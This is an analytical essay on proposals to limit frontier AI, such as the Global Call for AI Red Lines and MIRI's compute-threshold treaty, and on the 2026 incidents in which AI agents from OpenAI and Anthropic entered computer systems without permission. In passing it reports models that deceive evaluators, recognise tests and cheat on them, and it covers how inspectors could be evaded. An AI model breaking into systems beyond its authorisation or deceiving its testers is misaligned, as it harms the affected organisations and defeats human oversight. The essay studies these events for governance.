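In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading company did. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could sign it.

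In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, three organisations led by the French Center for AI Safety urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Red lines are AI uses or behaviours that an agreement would forbid outright. More than 200 public figures signed, including ten Nobel laureates, and the campaign's website later listed over 300.

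The organisers left out the word "extinction". One of them said that the word would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing, and that policymakers found losing "meaningful human control" a more concrete idea. The organisers also left the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Both decisions probably widened support, but the second left governments with a deadline for a rule that had not yet been drafted.

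The organisers hoped that governments would endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them at a UN dialogue in July. They also hoped that either the General Assembly or a group of willing ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations by the end of the year. The summit led to a New Delhi Declaration (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*). The UN dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. dpa-AFX reports in *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* that the next one is due in May 2027, which is after the organisers' end-of-2026 deadline.

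In September 2026, 22 leaders called for mandatory testing and asked UN members to consider a new oversight institution. Their statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Seven companies signed a text in Paris on 9 November, but it has no timetable or sanctions, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports. None of these steps opened treaty talks on limiting what general-purpose systems can do. Governments have come closest to the Call's goal on autonomous weapons, which are one of its examples, but the Geneva talks on those weapons run until 2028.

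Tens of thousands of people signed a separate October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement did not explain how anyone would recognise superintelligence before building it.

### Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours

Some of the Call's examples restrict what people do with AI, such as mass surveillance or passing software off as a human. Others restrict what a system can do, such as copying itself without permission or helping to make weapons of mass destruction.

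A ban on impersonating humans is fairly clear, because a company either tells its customers that they are talking to software or it doesn't. Some cases are borderline, such as a person sending messages that software drafted. Outsiders can check a public service by using it. Scharre and Lamberth describe this general approach as regulating a system's observable behaviour, and warn that a developer could change the behaviour with a software update, so inspectors would have to keep testing. The check fails against covert propaganda operations, because their operators hide who they are. The rule would therefore restrain companies that serve the public better than it would restrain intelligence agencies.

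For system behaviour, the Call suggests banning the development of AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself "without explicit human authorization". Readers of the announcement disagreed about what this covers. One objected that evolutionary algorithms, an ordinary programming technique, already involve programs that copy themselves. Another replied that such copies stay inside one experiment, unlike a program that spreads across the internet. Self-improvement is harder to define, because companies already use AI to write code and evaluate new models. A reader asked whether the rule would still work if a person approved whatever the AI proposed, a weakness it shares with rules on human control of weapons.

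This rule is also harder to verify. If a model does not copy itself when an evaluator gives it the chance, it may be unable to, the test may be poor, or the model may have recognised the test. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Geneva dialogue that tests had shown frontier models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested, according to dpa-AFX. A ban on development would also have to apply before release, while the model is on a company's own computers, which outsiders usually have no right to inspect.

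The legal scholar Matthijs Maas prefers rules about capabilities to bans on particular AI techniques, because a technique has many uses and seldom corresponds to one harm. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Maas's book on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) considers the lack of red lines against uncontrollable AI the main gap in global rules. But limiting development by capability requires knowing what a model will be able to do before training it, and nobody can predict that with confidence. A draft treaty of November 2025 therefore limits the amount of computation used in training, which can be counted in advance.

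### How the draft treaty would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

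The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs during training.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and only listed techniques are allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

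Leading models already exceeded the ban's proposed limit when the draft was written. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, since many are freely available and nobody could recall them. Scher and colleagues cite treaties that set limits below existing levels, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap ships.

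To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites. Each country would also give a new technical body a register of these clusters, update it every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their full speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

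Finding hidden clusters would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably locate one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the limit above which training is forbidden in about 12 days. The limit is deliberately low, and models trained well above it already exist, so passing it would not necessarily be a disaster. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, would take the same cluster more than three years, during which police, suppliers or an employee might expose it.

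New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. The draft would stop production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, and would generally bar sales to countries outside the agreement.

Inspectors would then check what the declared chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a sample of the work a data centre's operator claimed to have done. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would be switched off.

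The draft also bans research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and an offer of asylum.

If a country suspected a hidden site, it could ask for an inspection within 24 hours. The request would go to an executive council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree, so either could veto a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely heavily on their own satellites and spies, which the draft forbids members to obstruct. The veto is still a serious weakness, because these two countries run most of the projects that other members would want to inspect.

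A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the country hand over chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre, even in a country that never joined. They would have to publish their reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

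Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for such force. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. It's hard to imagine the United States or China accepting a strike on its own data centres because a treaty required it. The agreement would depend mostly on reciprocity between those two countries.

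### When the limits should end

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last as long as the danger does, perhaps for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which are problems in making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

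*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July 2026, reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their clauses on ending mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments can check them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is the easiest to check but is unrelated to whether AI has become safe. A period without accidents might show only that the limits were working, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict.

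Even a narrow safety condition is hard to write. Finke describes a test in which paid attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the computing limit, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The short notice is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

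Few governments would join a treaty that disarms them before they may leave and still exposes them to attack. Finke's version would be easier to leave, because a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected it to lapse would spend its last years preparing. Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty when they felt threatened, and a government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI would have a stronger reason to leave.

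### Objections and replies

AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a landmine. Scharre and Lamberth say that a promise of "no AI" would be like a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They add that governments still restricted some products of industry, such as poison gas, without closing chemical plants. This precedent supports limits on particular uses of AI, but it is less helpful for frontier models, whose useful and dangerous abilities come from the same training. The MIRI draft exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools, but would also ban general models that might have proved harmless.

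The value that countries would give up is probably the largest obstacle. Existing AI services could continue under the MIRI draft, so the loss would be the better systems that developers might have built. Scher and colleagues accept that countries would forgo useful capabilities, that industry would bear costs and that the United States would lose its lead. Armies would lose too, and Scharre and Lamberth note that military officials who see AI as "game-changing" will resist limits even if they are wrong about its value. Countries gave up CFCs and blinding lasers more easily because they had substitutes. Specialised AI might replace some uses of a more capable general model, but a government that wants the general model for military advantage would not regard specialised AI as a substitute.

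Monitoring chips is a response to the objection, also raised about autonomous weapons, that inspectors cannot see what software does. Large numbers of chips are much harder to hide or replace than software. But militaries and intelligence agencies have data centres too, and the draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to them, even though a rival would most suspect cheating there. Chips that securely report their own use would help, but Scher and colleagues think these are still two to five years from being ready.

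Better methods would also weaken any fixed limit over time. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues use. Their draft bans training runs above one threshold and leaves those below another, 100 times lower, unmonitored. If computation needs kept falling at that rate, a little over four years from now a developer could match today's forbidden models with a training run too small to need approval. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of seven.

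This is why the draft restricts research and lets officials lower the limits. Scher and colleagues call a research ban "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce than the rules on chips. Officials might be able to keep track of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A new method may also need only a few people and ordinary computers.

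The draft also depends on an August 2025 technical judgement that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. Once models can, limiting new training is no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor how existing models are used, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive and might become impossible.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, others would catch up in perhaps two years. They propose using trade, sanctions and, if necessary, force to get all other countries to join. This pressure would more plausibly work on countries that depend on imported chips than on a major power able to make its own.

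Controls on AI could be abused. Governments would gain lists of researchers, access to private data centres and the power to forbid publications. Two countries would govern AI for everyone else. According to a 2024 UN count cited by Chesterman, about a hundred states already belonged to none of the seven main international AI initiatives. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. If that is a realistic prospect, it is a greater danger than abuse of the controls, but someone who doubts that superintelligence is near would see only a new system of surveillance.

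### Doubts about the danger itself

Most of these replies assume that the risk is large. Scher and colleagues claim a broad consensus that AI systems with the wrong aims pose a significant threat of catastrophe, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more. Most respondents put it below 10 per cent.

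None of these estimates is based on observed frequencies, because nobody has built such a system. A sceptic can reasonably say that developers can study and correct today's failures, such as models cheating on tests or misleading users, and that these failures do not show that a later model would try to take control. If the chance of extinction is tiny, decades without better AI could delay medical advances and so cause more deaths than the ban would prevent. A sceptic may also distrust multiplying an enormous harm by a guessed probability, since the same reasoning could justify banning many things.

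Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous, so waiting for clear evidence may mean waiting too long. This argument supports caution, but it doesn't show how much caution is justified. It supports inspections and a prepared plan better than it supports a decades-long halt beginning now.

People can also support some limits without expecting extinction. President Alexander Stubb of Finland, who helped organise the September 2026 call, said he did not take a doomsday view, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He was worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and lethal autonomous systems. The organisers chose not to ask for a pause, which probably made the call easier to sign.

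### What supporters think could change

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty. In September 2026 Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* reported that Washington and Beijing had both rejected calls to slow development. Supporters expect this to change if leaders come to believe that superintelligence would threaten their own countries, whoever built it. Chesterman thinks major international institutions usually need a crisis to bring them about, as the United Nations needed the Second World War.

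Company leaders might also make a treaty easier to reach. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would prefer slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. If they are sincere, a treaty would remove their fear of being overtaken.

Even if leaders do not change their minds, governments could start recording where chips are, test ways of monitoring them and set up hotlines. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which dangers they take seriously and what would count as a solution. Scher and colleagues imagine a first diplomatic step in which the American and Chinese leaders jointly promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Like the pledges on nuclear launch decisions, this promise would require little of either country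 and be hard to check, but it could get officials used to meeting.

The political conditions for a limit may improve while the technical conditions worsen. More capable AI may frighten governments into negotiating, but by then more countries may have chips, some may have built secret data centres, and better methods may let developers use fewer chips.

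## The AI incidents of 2026 and the political response

In the summer of 2026, AI systems from leading companies entered computers without permission. The incidents tested whether such events alarm governments enough to accept limits on AI. By early December, the response included voluntary promises by companies, an agreement between the United States and China to report incidents, and a spoken understanding about military AI, none of which limits what a company may build.

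### What happened

In July, agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each step. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its own models.

In another case, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June. OpenAI reported no evidence that patient records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI's statement is reassuring, but the company was reporting on its own model.

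The Medicare case also shows a gap in the common proposal to test models before customers can use them. OpenAI was still training or evaluating the model when it entered the Australian system, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

Other incidents involved people using AI as a tool. Intruders who breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 used AI coding agents to exploit weaknesses and take large amounts of private data. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, which people depend on every day, but nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. The Medicare incident, by contrast, clearly involved AI but did no harm that the public could see.

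### Voluntary restraint

Official interest in AI safety had faded before 2026. Chesterman recalls that a British summit in 2023 led to AI safety institutes on several continents. Two years later, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. Many attendees said it was more like a trade show. He adds that attitudes showed signs of changing by mid-2026 because of worries about cybersecurity after Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the change therefore seems to have begun before the July break-in, in response to what a model could do.

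On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Companies also paused some of their work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on the subject on 12 September, and the UN Security Council held a briefing on AI later that month. On 29 September, the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies.

People who build a technology are credible when they warn of its dangers, but so were the atomic scientists of 1946, and their plan for international control still failed. The pauses are better evidence that the incidents changed minds, because a company that stops work loses time to its competitors. But a company can end its own pause at will and abandon a voluntary accord without breaking the law. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals, and a voluntary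 accord does little to show whether that has changed.

### A channel for reporting incidents

The main diplomatic response came from the United States and China. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side kept its restrictions on chip exports out of the proposal.

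Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the channel during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. They also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The two governments used different names for the dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American term could make it harder to campaign for a ban on superintelligence that spares most other AI, because if officials use the word for all AI, such a ban sounds like a ban on all of it.

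The dialogue began as part of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place in September during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. The AI talks therefore had a working forum and two senior officials who already met regularly. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about AI accidents, and economic officials may lack the technical knowledge that the IAEA brought to the negotiations after Chernobyl.

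The two leaders left the channel's rules undecided. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack by the other.

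The early-warning convention that followed Chernobyl had less of this problem, because neighbouring countries can measure radiation. A government that says nothing about an AI incident may never be found out. Australia might not know that a foreign model had entered a government website until the developer said so, and a company might not tell even its own government. The channel would work only if each country first required companies to report incidents.

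The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow is a more encouraging comparison because the test ban soon followed. But the American-Chinese talks have no draft treaty like the one diplomats had ready in 1963.

### The exchange planned for November

On 10 November Bessent, outlining Washington's aims for the next round, said he expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject.

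The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. Three days before that, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would extend the talks from reporting accidents to preventing them, but it would still not cover accidents during training.

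It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December, and they seem to have announced no limit on AI.

Some outside experts would start with smaller steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought trust would be easier to build through farm trade than through AI or chips. Small steps might make officials more comfortable with each other, but they provide little evidence that either government would accept a step that required a major sacrifice.

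### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

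The first rule covers every military decision, which would include a drone's choice of a single target, while the second covers only "major" actions and could leave out most drone strikes. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

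No written statement from the meeting included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's published account was more general than Bessent's, with Xinhua reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described, but the main public evidence for it is Bessent's interview.

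The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. Either government could have tried to turn the understanding into a rule that same week in Geneva. Instead, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons there while Bessent praised human control on television.

The United States also plans to expand its military's use of AI and drones. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for this purpose on 30 September. In June, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills to protect human judgement and accountability in the American military, but neither had passed by late November. Kelly introduced the bills before the July break-in, so they were not a response to it.

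### The restrictions with legal force

The clearest new restriction on AI capability was imposed by the United States on China. Washington has limited exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new controls target chip smuggling and stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. They have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026).

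The government acted after allegations that Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China, not because of the summer's incidents. The controls also do not restrain the American companies whose models were involved in those incidents.

China has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. This proposal comes closer than the other measures to a rule about a dangerous capability. But it has not been adopted, and it covers only exports, so Chinese companies and agencies could presumably keep building and using such tools at home.

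| Measure | Status by early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed by both leaders, with no published rules | Procedure: warning the other government |
| AI dialogue | First round held in September | Procedure: exchanging views |
| Shenzhen understanding | Spoken, with no monitoring | A use: major military actions |
| American chip controls | Legally binding | A capability: China's access to computing power |
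| Chinese export controls on AI tools | Proposed | A capability: hacking, but only for exports |
| Senator Kelly's bills | Not passed by late November | Procedure: human judgement in the American military |

Unlike an agreed limit, export controls are not reciprocal. China gains nothing from complying with American controls, and it has responded by trying to replace the restricted chips. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen model on chips it had designed, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from the Chinese company Huawei. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain".

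The countries that objected to export controls on poison gas in 1925 had a similar complaint. Delegates responded by banning the use of poison gas, and the ban also applied to producers.

The dispute also makes a future treaty harder to verify. If China makes more of its own chips, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories to count them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled. If American agencies and the manufacturer cannot keep track of exported chips, a new international inspectorate would have trouble too. The ban on renting chips abroad is more useful as a precedent, because a treaty would also have to cover developers who train models in someone else's data centre.

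### The case against limits

Trump's objection is mainly about what the United States would lose. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". After the summit he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

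His language had softened since September, but he named no rule he would accept. An American president who expects regulation to cost trillions may agree to share information but refuse to limit what companies build, and so far the government has done roughly that.

Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes this, he would expect to lose by agreeing to stop, unless he could be certain that China had stopped too. But he added that no other country was close to the United States and China. If that is right, a limit would need only two parties at first, which is one of the conditions that make arms control more feasible.

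Bessent said that AI-based attacks come from "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025, after it disrupted a hacking operation carried out mostly by a Claude agent. It said the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it "crucial for cyber defense".

The defensive argument has some merit when the threat is criminals or hostile states. If attackers already have capable models, a hospital or power company may need one to find its own weaknesses before they do. But the argument doesn't address the accidents of 2026, which the developers' own systems caused. American companies made the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the model that entered the Australian system, so Bessent was wrong to attribute every such attack to Chinese models. Blaming a rival allowed him to treat the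 attacks as a reason to build faster, when they were a reason for caution.

People inside the industry disagree. In an essay published on 22 November, *Superintelligence is Arriving*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He asked researchers to leave the "default path", though VOA's account mentions no law or treaty he wanted.

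Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, drew a stronger conclusion from the essay. She called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. A complete ban therefore had at least one supporter in Congress by November, though her statement does not show how many other members would vote for one.

### How the incidents measure up as a warning shot

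Researchers who want to halt frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for an event that leads to effective action. The table gives rough verdicts on whether the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems meet them.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | The incidents happened |
| Timely | Probably | Governments could still act, though nobody knows how long that will last |
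| Visceral | Mostly not | The known harm was to computer systems and hard to picture |
| Sudden | Partly | The public learned of several events separately |
| Unexpected | Partly | People had warned of such behaviour for years |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI itself said that its model entered the Medicare service |
| Backlash | Partly | Some companies paused, but Washington still wanted to stay ahead |
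| Response available | Partly | Draft treaties existed, but no leading AI power sponsored one |

The incidents were easier to attribute than the researchers had feared an AI-assisted pandemic would be. A developer can keep a record of what its model did, and in the Medicare case OpenAI made its account public, but attribution of this kind depends on companies choosing to disclose. If only the companies that disclose incidents face tighter rules, companies will have a reason to disclose less.

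The incidents were weakest on visceral harm. A break-in at a company that mostly serves developers, or at a statistics website, gives a campaign nothing like the photographs of people injured by mines. That alone does not explain the limited response, because the officials who would negotiate a treaty did not need photographs to understand what had happened. By September, Trump and Xi took the danger of accidents seriously enough to discuss it in person, but Trump, at least, still saw more to gain from the race than from a limit.

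Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that AI mistakes would keep killing people until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He said that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone first defines which decisions people must make. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and should work them out before one happens.

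Such scenarios could fill some of the gaps in the incident channel. If American and Chinese officials agreed in advance that a model breaking into a foreign government's network required a warning within hours, the next such incident would test whether they followed that rule. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
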